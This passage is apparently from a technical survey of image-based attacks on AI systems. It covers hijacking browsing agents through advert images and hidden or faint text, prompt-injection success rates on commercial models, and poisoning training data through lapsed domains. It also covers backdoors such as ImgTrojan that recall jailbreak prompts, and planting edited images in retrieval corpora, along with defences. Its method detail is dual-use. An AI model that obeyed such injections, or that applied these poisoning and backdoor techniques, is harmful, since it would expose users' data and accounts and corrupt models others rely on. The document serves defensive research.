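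This lets a malicious advert steal from the page around it by instructing the agent to copy text from that page into a form inside the advert's frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas in agent mode, and also the reverse, in which the outer page steals from the frame. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete prompt injection. Their experiment therefore shows what a successful injection could reach, but not how often injections succeed. For the other three assistants that read foreign frames, the only remaining barrier was the model's refusal to follow the page's instructions. The researchers tried only a simple request and expect that cleverer ones could get through.

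An agent that also reads the page's code can leak information that a screenshot doesn't show. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could both read a password that the screen showed as dots.

### Hijacking an agent from an advert slot

Dai and colleagues then tested whether one advert can control an agent without any readable instruction. They argue that earlier attacks on screenshots, including Aichberger and colleagues' 2025 malicious image patches, often needed control over much of the page or left visibly unnatural noise. In their attack, the attacker may change only a square of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280×720 screenshot, that legitimately belongs to an advertiser or merchant.

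The attack starts from the image already in the slot. A diffusion model partly redraws it, and the attacker steers each step of the redrawing towards a picture that changes the agent's plan. Small pixel changes in the darkest areas, where people are least likely to notice them, do the rest. If $M$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the slot and 0 outside, $p$ is the redrawn picture and $\delta$ is the pixel changes, the agent sees

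$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - M) + \text{Pad}(p + \delta) \odot M$$

where $x$ is the original screenshot, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and "Pad" puts the small picture in its place on the page. As with other perturbations, the attacker adjusts $p$ and $\delta$ until the model is likely to write the wanted plan word for word.

A tenth of the picture can outweigh the rest because of how these models distribute attention. When the model writes its next word, it gives each visual token $i$ a weight

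$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$ now stands for what the model is looking for, $k_i$ for what the token offers and $d$ for a scaling constant. The weights always add up to 1, so the advert can gain only if the rest of the page loses. Suppose a screenshot has 1,000 tokens, 100 of them in the advert, and all have equal scores. The advert gets 10% of the attention. If the attacker raises the advert's scores by 4, each of its tokens counts about 55 times as much as before, and the advert's share rises to about 86%.

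Dai and colleagues tested 163 tasks on 137 real websites. In one task, the user asked the agent to add a television series to a watchlist, and the attacker wanted it to click a button in an advert instead. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent chose the attacker's action and button. For SeeAct, this means both stages went wrong.

| Attack | SeeAct with LLaVA-1.6 | SeeAct with Llama-3.2-11B | SeeAct with Phi-4 | SeeAct with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OpenClaw with Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
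|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, in the slot | 90.4% | 70.2% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| WebInject, a perturbation of the whole screen | 75.4% | 18.4% | 17.2% | 41.7% | 25.8% |
| Pop-up | 6.7% | 8.1% | 3.7% | 9.8% | 25.2% |
| Plain written instruction, in the slot | 6.0% | 8.6% | 3.7% | 16.0% | 30.7% |
| Written instruction to ignore the context, in the slot | 4.9% | 7.9% | 4.3% | 27.0% | 44.2% |

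The comparison is somewhat unfair to WebInject. Its code was not public, so Dai and colleagues rebuilt it without the part that prepares for different screens.

With Llama, MIRAGE changed the plan in 95.0% of tasks but the final action in only 70.2%. An agent that has to find the button in the page's code can therefore still act correctly after its plan has been changed, although this extra step helped much less with the other models.

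These high rates depend on the attacker having the model's weights and using the rest of the screenshot and the agent's prompt to optimise the image. A real advertiser wouldn't normally know what the user had asked, and the page would look different in a wider window or next to another advert. Each image took about an hour to make. All the models tested are small and open, and Dai and colleagues name closed models as a limitation. MIRAGE optimises each image through the whole model to produce an exact sentence, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that images built this way rarely work on a different model. MIRAGE is therefore a serious threat to someone who runs a popular open model with a standard agent, but much weaker evidence about Claude or GPT. AdInject, a 2025 attack that also arrives through adverts, needs no access to the model's weights.

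MIRAGE also looked less suspicious than other, often cruder attacks such as pop-ups. Thirty people each saw ten pairs of screenshots, one with MIRAGE and one with another attack, and picked the one that looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons according to the paper's table, although its text says eight. People might still notice MIRAGE without another attack to compare it with.

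### How often attacks work on current commercial models

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 has the most detailed figures for browsing. The company built 129 test environments in which the agent is certain to see an attack, either in a screenshot or by reading the page. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems in order to test them, wrote the attacks and had ten attempts at each environment. These are the rates for the models alone, without the safeguards that Anthropic's products add:

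| Model | Attempts that succeeded, with thinking | Environments broken at least once, with thinking | Attempts that succeeded, without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 4.30% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 17.8% |

Opus 5 is a large improvement on Opus 4.8, but the more capable models in the table aren't always safer. Mythos 5 is much more capable than Sonnet 5 and failed about 30 times as often. Extra thinking made Opus 4.8 considerably worse and Opus 5 slightly better. Anthropic recorded no successful attack on Opus 5 when the model's strongest safeguards were on.

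The successes also cluster. A rate of 3.70% over 1,290 attempts is about 48 successes. If every attempt had had the same 3.70% chance, the attack would have succeeded at least once in about 40 environments, since the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.963^{10} \approx 31\%$. It succeeded in only 11, where more than four attempts in ten worked. An attacker who finds one of these environments can therefore succeed far more often than the average rate suggests.

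The other main test comes from Gray Swan, a security company that holds public competitions to attack AI models. In 28 scenarios, entrants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. Gray Swan and its partners, including the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, kept 1,130 submitted attacks that worked across many models. The next table compares the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds with what that chance would be if the attempts were independent.

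| Model | One attempt | At least one success in 15 attempts | The same, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The last column is $1-(1-p)^{15}$, where $p$ is the success rate for one attempt. For Opus 5 this is $1 - 0.998^{15} \approx 3.0\%$, which is 1.5 times the measured 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap probably arises, again, because some situations are much weaker than others. Suppose 98% of situations never break and each attempt on the remaining 2% succeeds one time in ten. The average for one attempt is then 0.2%, but 15 attempts succeed in only 1.6% of situations, because extra attempts on the strong ones are wasted. An attacker therefore gains less from retrying than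 the formula predicts, and more from choosing a weak situation.

The two tests rank the models differently. Mythos 5 did well on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 2.6% after 15 attempts, but badly in the browser test. Sonnet 5 was best in the browser test but reached 5.9% on the benchmark. The browser test is therefore the better guide to how an agent will handle web pages, even though it covers only Claude models. Anthropic reports that robustness to indirect injection improved again in the later Mythos 5.1.

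Comparisons between companies are harder. Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own models without added safeguards and on competitors' public services, which may include some. The competitors still did worse, though this difference should favour them. The best of them, Meta's Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% after 15 attempts. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who adapts to one model would probably do better against it. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published. Only Anthropic reported results for browser agents and showed how the rate grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

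Rates from different tests don't show a trend either. In 2025, Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a browser without safeguards. That test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, so comparing its rate with the one for Opus 4.8 doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was four times worse.

None of these figures isolates attacks delivered through images. The browser test mixes screenshots with page text, and the Gray Swan scenarios mix coding and other tools with screen use. The attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 environments could all have relied on text, or mostly on images. Separate rates for images and text would be more useful to a developer deciding whether an agent should view screenshots or only read page text. The closest published evidence is Zhao and colleagues' test of text hidden by scale, in which two agents took harmful actions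 in about 4% of runs.

### What is on the live web

Laboratory tests put an attack in front of the agent every time. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked at how often real pages contain one. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 known phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Searches with two other tools brought the total to 15,387 injections.

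Most of these injections were not attacks on users. In the crawl, site owners had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own pages, often to confuse or turn away programs that copy content. Visitors' comments and other posts accounted for 1.8%. More than half of the full set were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts.

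An agent that works from screenshots would see few of these injections. About 70% were in parts of the page's code that browsers never display, such as comments. Of the rest, Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 visible on the rendered page, or 1.5% of all the injections. They classed another 2,397 as hidden at least partly by low contrast. A model might read some of those, as Comet read pale blue text on yellow, but many were also tiny or covered. Even if a model could read them all, it would see at most 17% of the injections in screenshots.

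It is unknown how many injections are inside pictures. The search covered only text and could not have found any, so its results are not evidence that tampered pictures are rare. One injection was in an image tag, which is part of the page's code, not the picture. Khodayari and colleagues say the search would miss attacks on agents that use screenshots.

The researchers also gave 100 of the injections to 13 models and asked for a summary of each page. When the page arrived as plain text, the models obeyed 3.9% of the time. The researchers tested four formats, none of which was a screenshot. Together, the two numbers give a rough background risk. An agent that opened random pages as plain text would obey a planted instruction about once in three million pages, and the usual result would be a spoiled summary.

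That is far lower than the 3.70% for Opus 5, but the two rates measure different things. The laboratory rate covers only cases where the agent meets a professional's attack, while the live rate also includes pages with no attack. The live rate is the better guide to how often everyday browsing goes wrong now. It is a poor guide to the risk for a person with access to valuable accounts, whom an attacker may lead to a prepared page. The crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and would miss an advert that a server chooses when the page is viewed. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google report that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

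### Controls for browsing agents

A list of permitted sites keeps an agent away from pages an attacker has prepared. It works well for narrow jobs, such as checking prices at five suppliers, but badly for open research. The list has to cover frames as well as pages, or a permitted newspaper's site will still load adverts from anywhere. Even then, the list can't stop a merchant from posting a tampered photo on a permitted shopping site. Lists of forbidden sites limit the damage instead. Claude for Chrome, for example, blocks its agent from sensitive sites such as banks. Google describes a more flexible version, in which Chrome's agent may use only sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how the browser decides what is related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision.

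Ad blocking removes the cheapest way to put a picture on somebody else's page. It should stop a MIRAGE image in a normal advert frame, because the picture never loads. Blockers will usually let sponsored listings and product photos through, since these often come from the shop's own server. A browser could also cover every frame from another site before it takes the screenshot. This would restore some of the separation between sites that a screenshot removes, because the agent could no longer read those frames or follow instructions shown in them. However, it would also hide frames the user needs, such as a payment form or a map.

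Logged-out browsing takes away most of what an attacker could gain, though it doesn't make the model more resistant. In the Comet attack, a logged-out assistant would have found no email address on the account page. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and start it only when the user explicitly asks. Atlas lets users choose whether its agent is logged in, but the choice persists, so a user who allows it for one task also allows it for the next. Many tasks need an account, and for these a separate browser profile that holds only that account is a reasonable compromise. A hijacked shopping agent could still buy the wrong product, but it couldn't open the user's mail.

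Software can find content that only a person or only the model would notice by running text recognition on the screenshot and comparing the result with the text in the page's code. Words that appear in the code but not on the screen are suspicious, and Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of injections of this kind. About half of them were in response headers, which the server sends ahead of the page's code, so the comparison would miss them. Words that appear only in the pixels come from a picture, like Comet's faint letters. These are much harder to judge because logos, charts and most adverts also contain words. It makes more sense to mark the words as untrusted and check whether they give instructions than to reject every such page, which would make the agent useless. The check depends on text recognition that reads faint letters at least as well as the model does.

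A MIRAGE image passes this comparison because it contains no words. A product photo with a false label also passes if the shop's description makes the same false claim. To defend against both, the agent can check its next step against the user's request. For example, clicking on an advert doesn't match a request to add a series to a watchlist. A program can detect this mismatch from the request and the proposed click alone, without being exposed to the image in the screenshot.

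## Scraped web images that end up in training data

A picture that a scraper copies into a training set can affect every user of the model, because it acts through the model's weights. A hostile web page can affect only the agents that open it while it is online.

An attacker has to plant the image months before training, without knowing which developers will download it, how they will resize it or which filters they will run. The attacker gets no feedback until someone releases the trained model. But the damage is hard to undo, because a developer can't simply delete one example's influence from the weights. The most reliable remedy is to find the bad examples and train again without them.

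### Buying lapsed web addresses

Many image datasets are published as lists of image URLs and captions, and users download the images themselves. This saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but the image a user downloads may not be the one the publisher saw. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call attacks that exploit this mismatch split-view poisoning.

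An attacker can, without hacking any site, replace images in a dataset that lists web addresses. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register it. The buyer then controls every address on that domain in the dataset and can serve a new picture to everyone who downloads the dataset later, while the caption stays as the dataset's publisher recorded it.

In 2022, the researchers checked ten datasets and found that between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or roughly 40,000, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05%. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because domains had expired during the nearly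 one year its publishers took to collect them.

People were still downloading these lists. The researchers bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error instead of a picture, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Researchers simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For a target word such as "apple", they chose 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains they could have bought. They replaced these images with copies of one unrelated picture and trained a CLIP encoder from scratch. CLIP training pulls the encodings of a picture and its caption together, so the encoder learned to associate the unrelated picture with "apple". The attack worked for six of ten chosen pictures. A similar attack using captions marked as unsafe made an image generator's safety filter reject nine of ten harmless pictures. Each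 attack altered only 0.00025% of the dataset, but it changed how the encoder classified one particular picture and didn't make it misread apples in general.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one such domain in CC3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million images, but it belonged to a domain reseller serving adverts. They found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M, though the search is now several years old.

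### What publishers have changed

The standard defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file's exact bytes. The publisher records the hash when it collects the image, and the downloader discards any file whose hash differs. After the researchers' warning, the publishers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. *DataComp* (2023) lists a hash for every image in its CommonPool collection as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". LAION (2024), the non-profit that publishes the LAION lists, used hashes from early 2023 to keep changed images out of its revised Re-LAION-5B.

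Publishers still release lists of image addresses. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), anyone who wants CommonPool's 12.8 billion samples has to scrape them from the web. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of another dataset, Incidents1M, from old addresses, many of them dead. Its downloader checks that each file has arrived complete, but an attacker's image would also pass this check.

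Hash checks also discard a lot of data. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of its pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 62%, probably almost all because a site had resized or re-encoded them. LAION-400M's publishers made the check optional for this reason, so it protects only users who turn it on.

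A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but attackers can design a poisoned picture to match it.

### How a poisoned pair changes a model

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) showed that a poisoned image-caption pair can look entirely correct. To make a model describe junk food as healthy, an attacker takes a photo of a nutritious meal, writes a caption that praises its vitamins, and alters the photo slightly so that a vision encoder represents it like a photo of junk food. Jia and colleagues used the same kind of optimisation, but here the altered photo goes into the training data instead of a prompt.

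A person who checks the altered photo sees a healthy meal with an accurate caption. During training, the photo's encoding resembles that of junk food, so the model learns to associate junk food with the caption's text about vitamins. It then describes unaltered photos of junk food in the same favorable terms.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 image–caption pairs plus a small number of poisoned samples. With just over 50 poisoned samples, the model mistook Donald Trump for Joe Biden more than 95% of the time and a check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Poisoned samples made using other models also worked, though less well, and JPEG compression before training stopped only one of four attacks. The video-game result is harder to interpret because the unpoisoned model already described gaming as good for physical health for about half the test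 images.

In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) replaced the captions of some training images with a jailbreak prompt, leaving the images unchanged. The model learned to recall the prompt when given one of those images, so a user could upload the image and then ask a harmful question. When 92 of the 9,198 training images were poisoned, the better of the two prompts tested succeeded on 83.5% of harmful requests. With one poisoned image it still succeeded on 60.0%, compared with 8.8% for a model trained on clean data. The other prompt succeeded on 28.1% with 92 poisoned images and on none with one. The paper gives the share for 92 poisoned images as 0.01%, but it is 1%.

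The paper's claims about stealth and persistence are weaker than they look. Tao and colleagues report that 78% of poisoned pairs passed a common filter for caption–image similarity, but for that test they added the original caption after the jailbreak prompt. Poisons in that form succeeded only 17.1% of the time with the better prompt. Tao and colleagues also say that the attack mostly survived further training on clean data. This was true for the weaker prompt, but the better prompt's success rate fell from 83.5% to 20.3%, about the rate for an unmodified LLaVA-1.5.

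The two attacks also need different access. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can't change captions, so ImgTrojan requires the attacker's own page or a dataset that accepts contributions. A domain buyer could in principle use a Shadowcast image wherever the existing caption suits it.

### Recent attacks and the access they need

Much of the work since then plants backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a trigger appears in the input. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that some image triggers worked poorly when 1% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data was poisoned, but all of them worked well at about 5%. *CBV* (2026) uses natural-looking images with correct labels, and its attack on the same model succeeded 60% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned and nearly 80% with 4%. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also tests the newer Qwen3-VL, with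 300 poisoned images among 6,000 training images.

An attacker could realistically poison these shares of a small fine-tuning set that a developer assembles from public sources, but not of a large crawl. Poisoning 5% of LAION-400M would take about 20 million images, seven times as many as Carlini and colleagues found on its expired domains. *FreqDoor* (2026) poisons 40% of the training pairs, which in practice requires control of the dataset.

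*BadCLIP++* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can only plant data from those who train the model themselves and publish it. A developer who adopts such a published model, or just its vision encoder, can inherit the backdoor without scraping anything, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also warns.

Poisoning can also expose other people's data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker picked 100 samples from a training set of 200,000 and made 100 poisons for each. The attacker's success rate at extracting these samples from the trained models rose from 1–7% to 98%, with no loss of accuracy that would have alerted the developer.

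### Does a bigger dataset need more poison?

The success of poisoning does not seem to depend on the poisoned share of the training data, so attackers may not need to plant more images as datasets grow, and large models may be no safer than small ones. The best evidence for this comes from text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

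The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of the training data fell from 0.0035% for the smallest models to 0.00016% for the largest, without weakening the attack. The researchers suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning from fewer examples.

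The 250 figure is not an estimate of how many pictures an attacker needs. None of these models took images, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the poisons went straight into training without passing a filter. In a separate test, further training on clean data also slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

Results with images are at least consistent with the idea that the count matters more than the share:

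| Attack | Poisons per target | Share of training data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, CLIP trained from scratch | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% of ten pictures |
| *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, fine-tuning | 100 | 0.05% | 98% extraction rate |
| Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning | just over 50 | 1.4% | over 80% and over 95% on two tasks |

The shares differ by a factor of more than 5,000 and the counts by a factor of about 20, but the attacks have different goals, so the table can't settle the question. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons captions in CLIP training, offers a more direct test. When its dataset grew and the poisoned share stayed fixed, the attack's success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisons and then levelled off. One type of attack reached that plateau with 35 poisons per target image, though a noisier dataset needed more. A large multimodal version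 of the text experiment would be much better evidence.

### Controls before training

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies recommend that dataset publishers hash every image, periodically re-scrape the images on their own lists, and remove or review any that have changed. Users should check the hashes when they download the images. This keeps out images swapped in by someone who later buys a domain, provided the publisher computed the hash when it first collected the image.

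A less wasteful rule would accept a changed picture if the domain has kept its owner, and hold it back if the domain has lapsed or changed owners. Carlini and colleagues' search suggests this rule would discard few pictures. Among CC3M domains with more than ten images, only three had changed pictures and a new purchase date, and two of those still had their original owners. However, the rule misses hacked sites, and ownership is hard to track. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026), a study of domain names, notes that the public records it relies on leave out most country-code domains, such as those ending in .de, and can miss domains that exist only briefly.

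Waiting before finalizing a snapshot helps most on sites where people review changes. English Wikipedia's editors undo about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would keep most of it out of the snapshot. Ordinary websites have no such editors, so their images need to be checked during the delay.

Deduplication would have greatly weakened the simulated LAION attack, which used 1,000 copies of each picture, but only if it compared the downloaded images themselves. CommonPool's publishers removed duplicate URLs and pictures that also appeared in test sets, but neither step detects one picture repeated across many URLs. An attacker can also evade image deduplication by making every poisoned image different, as Xu and colleagues did.

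A caption-image consistency filter scores how well each picture fits its text and drops poor matches. It should catch an unrelated picture captioned "apple", but only if the developer runs it again after downloading, because the publisher's scores apply to its original copy and not to a picture that has since replaced it.

A Shadowcast pair on the attacker's own page could pass all of these checks. The hash matches because the file was already poisoned when the publisher collected it. The domain hasn't changed hands, no other image is identical, and the caption is true. A consistency filter might flag the pair if it used the same encoder as the attacker, which represents the healthy meal as junk food. A filter with a different encoder would probably match the meal to its caption and accept the pair. Xu and colleagues tested no filters.

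Catching such pairs requires comparing examples across the whole dataset. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, reason that poisons must reinforce one another to change a model, and that this leaves patterns even when each pair looks normal. One of their six measures compares each caption with the captions of similar pictures:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_i} t_i\cdot t_j$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of the $k$ images most similar to image $i$, $t_i$ is a vector that encodes its caption, and the product $t_i\cdot t_j$ measures how similar two captions are. A low score means similar images have quite different captions. Other measures detect phrases that recur across the dataset or that make a caption fit its neighbours worse. TraceGuard ranks every example on each measure and removes those near the top of several rankings.

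Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean examples. After training on the filtered data, the attack metric was at most 1% in 13 of the 19. If the filter missed poisons at random, an attacker who needed 1,000 to survive would have to plant about 62,500. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled more images than that in LAION-400M, but probably too few with captions that contained the right word. Repeating the pattern that many times would also make it easier to find.

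Attackers who know the method can still defeat it in some tests. The method also removes examples from datasets that contain no poison. At its average removal rate, filtering LAION-400M would discard about 22 million clean images.

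## Images stored in a retrieval corpus

A poisoned image in a retrieval corpus, unlike one in a training set, leaves the model unchanged, so an operator who finds the file can stop the attack by deleting it. But the attack can start much sooner than one through training data, because the attacker only has to wait for the system to index the image.

### How a question finds a picture

When an image enters the corpus, the retriever converts it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places pictures with similar content close together. CLIP and similar models place text in the same space, so the retriever can compare a typed question directly with a photograph. It usually measures cosine similarity:

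$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question and $d$ is the embedding of a stored record. The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The retriever passes the $K$ best-scoring records to the model, which uses them to answer the question. In most of the experiments below, $K$ is between one and five.

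Systems differ in what they compare, and this determines what an attacker has to tamper with:

- Some compare the question with the image itself.
- Some have a model write a caption for each image and compare the question with the caption.
- Some combine the two. If a user asks a question $u$ about their own photo $I_q$, the query embedding is $f_I(I_q) + f_T(u)$, where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text encoders. Each record's embedding is the same kind of sum, over its image and caption.
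- Some store screenshots of document pages, which preserve charts and tables that text extraction would lose.

A system may also add a reranker, a multimodal model that looks at the retriever's first picks and keeps only those it judges relevant.

### Being found and being believed

A poisoned record has to meet two conditions, which Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, adapted from earlier work on text. The retrieval condition is that the poisoned record $P$ scores higher for the target question $Q$ than every genuine record $D_i$:

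$$\text{sim}\big(f(Q), f(P)\big) > \text{sim}\big(f(Q), f(D_i)\big) \quad \text{for all } i$$

The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer $A$ when it sees the poisoned record:

$$\text{VLM}(Q, P) = A$$

The first condition is stricter than necessary. If the retriever returns three records, the poisoned one only needs to rank in the top three, although the model then also sees two genuine records that may contradict it.

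An image can rank highly in retrieval but have little effect on the model's answer, or the reverse. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) asked two commercial models to make misleading document pages for one target question. Pages from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in 60–100% of tests, depending on the retriever, but barely moved the answer towards the attacker's. Pages from GPT-5 moved it much further but ranked first in only 20–40% of tests.

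An attack's overall success rate is roughly the rate at which the retriever ranks the attacker's image first, multiplied by the rate at which the model gives the attacker's answer when it receives that image. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, added edited photographs to a corpus of 30,000 images. With the best of three image retrievers, the edited photograph ranked first for 84.1% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer 69.5% of the time when it received that photograph. The product is 58.4%, and the highest overall success rate they measured with an image retriever was 59.0%. Halving either rate should therefore roughly halve the attack's success.

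### Why stored images get more trust than web images

Operators choose what goes into a corpus and often keep it behind a login, so its contents look vetted. They also add retrieval because they want the model to rely on the records instead of its own memory. The six models Liang and colleagues tested answered 49.3% of questions about details in photographs correctly without retrieval and 83.6% with the genuine photograph. But this reliance also lets false records mislead a model. When a model already knew the right answer but received an edited photograph, it gave the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time.

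This trust is often misplaced. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seller who adds a manipulated product photo to mislead a shopping assistant. Shereen and colleagues consider an outsider who publishes a page on a public site that the operator later crawls. The "internal" image then comes from the web, and the system may no longer have a record of its origin.

### FAIRP: an irrelevant picture with an accurate caption

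Ju, Chen and colleagues showed in *FAIRP* (November 2026) that an attacker who controls only the pixels can still succeed when an operator accepts pictures from contributors but writes all the captions itself.

The attacker starts with a picture that has nothing to do with the target question and makes small changes to it, so that its embedding moves towards that of the question. Let $s$ be the similarity between the image and the query, and $b^*$ the score of the best genuine record. The attacker minimises the retrieval loss

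$$\mathcal{L}_r = \max(0,\; b^* + \kappa - s)$$

where $\kappa$ is a safety margin. If $b^* = 0.60$, $\kappa = 0.10$ and $s = 0.45$, the loss is $0.60 + 0.10 - 0.45 = 0.25$. The optimiser keeps adjusting pixels until $s$ reaches 0.70, when the loss becomes zero.

The margin is necessary because the system will add its own caption, which describes the unrelated picture and lowers the record's score. In a simplified example, the record's score is the average of its image and caption scores. If the caption scores 0.40 and the image scores 0.70, the record averages 0.55 and ranks below the genuine record at 0.60. To outrank it, the image would have to score above 0.80, a margin of more than 0.20.

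Two further terms keep the picture inconspicuous:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_r + \mu \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda \mathcal{L}_s$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_c$ rises if the captioning model becomes less likely to write the caption it gave the original picture, and $\mathcal{L}_s$ rises if the picture looks unnatural. The weights $\mu$ and $\lambda$ set how much each matters. When the same model did both retrieval and captioning, including $\mathcal{L}_c$ raised the share of captions that stayed identical from 1.8% to 73.2% for one model and from 0.4% to 79.4% for another, with little change in the attack's success. This is possible because the two tasks depend on partly different areas of a picture. Ju and colleagues blurred small squares one at a time and found that the most sensitive fifth of positions for retrieval and for captioning overlapped by 30.9%, compared with 20.1% expected by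 chance.

The attack was tested on a corpus of 481,782 records, with three retrievers and four answering models. With three poisoned images for each question, it succeeded 77.6% of the time on average. In a second version, the attacker targeted the average embedding of a group of similar questions, such as those about the same kind of object. This version used 75 images to cover 25 categories and succeeded 51.6% of the time.

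These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong without retrieval and right with the clean corpus. An attack counted as successful if a poisoned record reached the top three and the answer became wrong. Any wrong answer counted, including "Unknown", which one model gave for *Vitis labrusca*, a grape species it had previously identified correctly. Across all questions in the first version, average accuracy fell from 30.4% to 17.2%, almost exactly the 17.4% that the models achieved without retrieval, so the attack mostly cancelled the benefit of the corpus. In the category version, accuracy fell by only about five percentage points.

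FAIRP also requires the attacker to have white-box access to the retriever's image encoder and the captioning model, and to know the target question and the user's photo, or have a pool of similar ones. The attacker doesn't need to know the answering model. When Ju and colleagues used the poisoned images against a different retriever, at least one reached the top three for only 3% of questions. An operator who uses a popular open retriever unchanged is therefore much more exposed than one whose retriever is private. Fine-tuning an open retriever may not be enough protection, since Schlarmann and Hein's perturbed images still worked after fine-tuning, though in a different kind of attack.

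### Vis-Poison: a relevant picture with a false detail

Vis-Poison, from August 2026, requires no access to the system's components. The attacker takes a genuine photograph that answers the target question and changes only the detail that determines the answer. For the question "How many toes does a rooster have?", the attacker would edit the rooster's foot. One model plans the edit, an image editor carries it out, and a model then checks whether the result supports the false answer.

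The picture still shows a rooster, so the retriever finds it for questions about roosters. The captioning model usually describes the whole scene and leaves out the toes. When the question is about the foot, the answering model includes the false detail in its answer.

With one edited image per question and 30,000-image corpora, the attack succeeded end to end in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases, depending on the corpus, the retrieval method and the answering model. These rates exclude failed edits. The first edit was usable for 73% of questions, so an attacker making one attempt per question would succeed roughly 29% to 48% of the time. The corpora were also general photo collections and probably contained few genuine pictures of the same subject. In a real encyclopaedia or product catalogue, the edited photograph would compete with more of them.

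Colour changes worked best, producing the attacker's answer for 86.9% of retrieved images, compared with 53.9% for layout changes. The method also suits only questions that a picture can answer. Ju and colleagues point out that 801 of their 1,000 test questions concerned facts such as a building's construction year, which an edited photograph can't easily falsify. FAIRP can spoil the answers to those questions but can't determine what the model says instead.

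### What other attackers control and know

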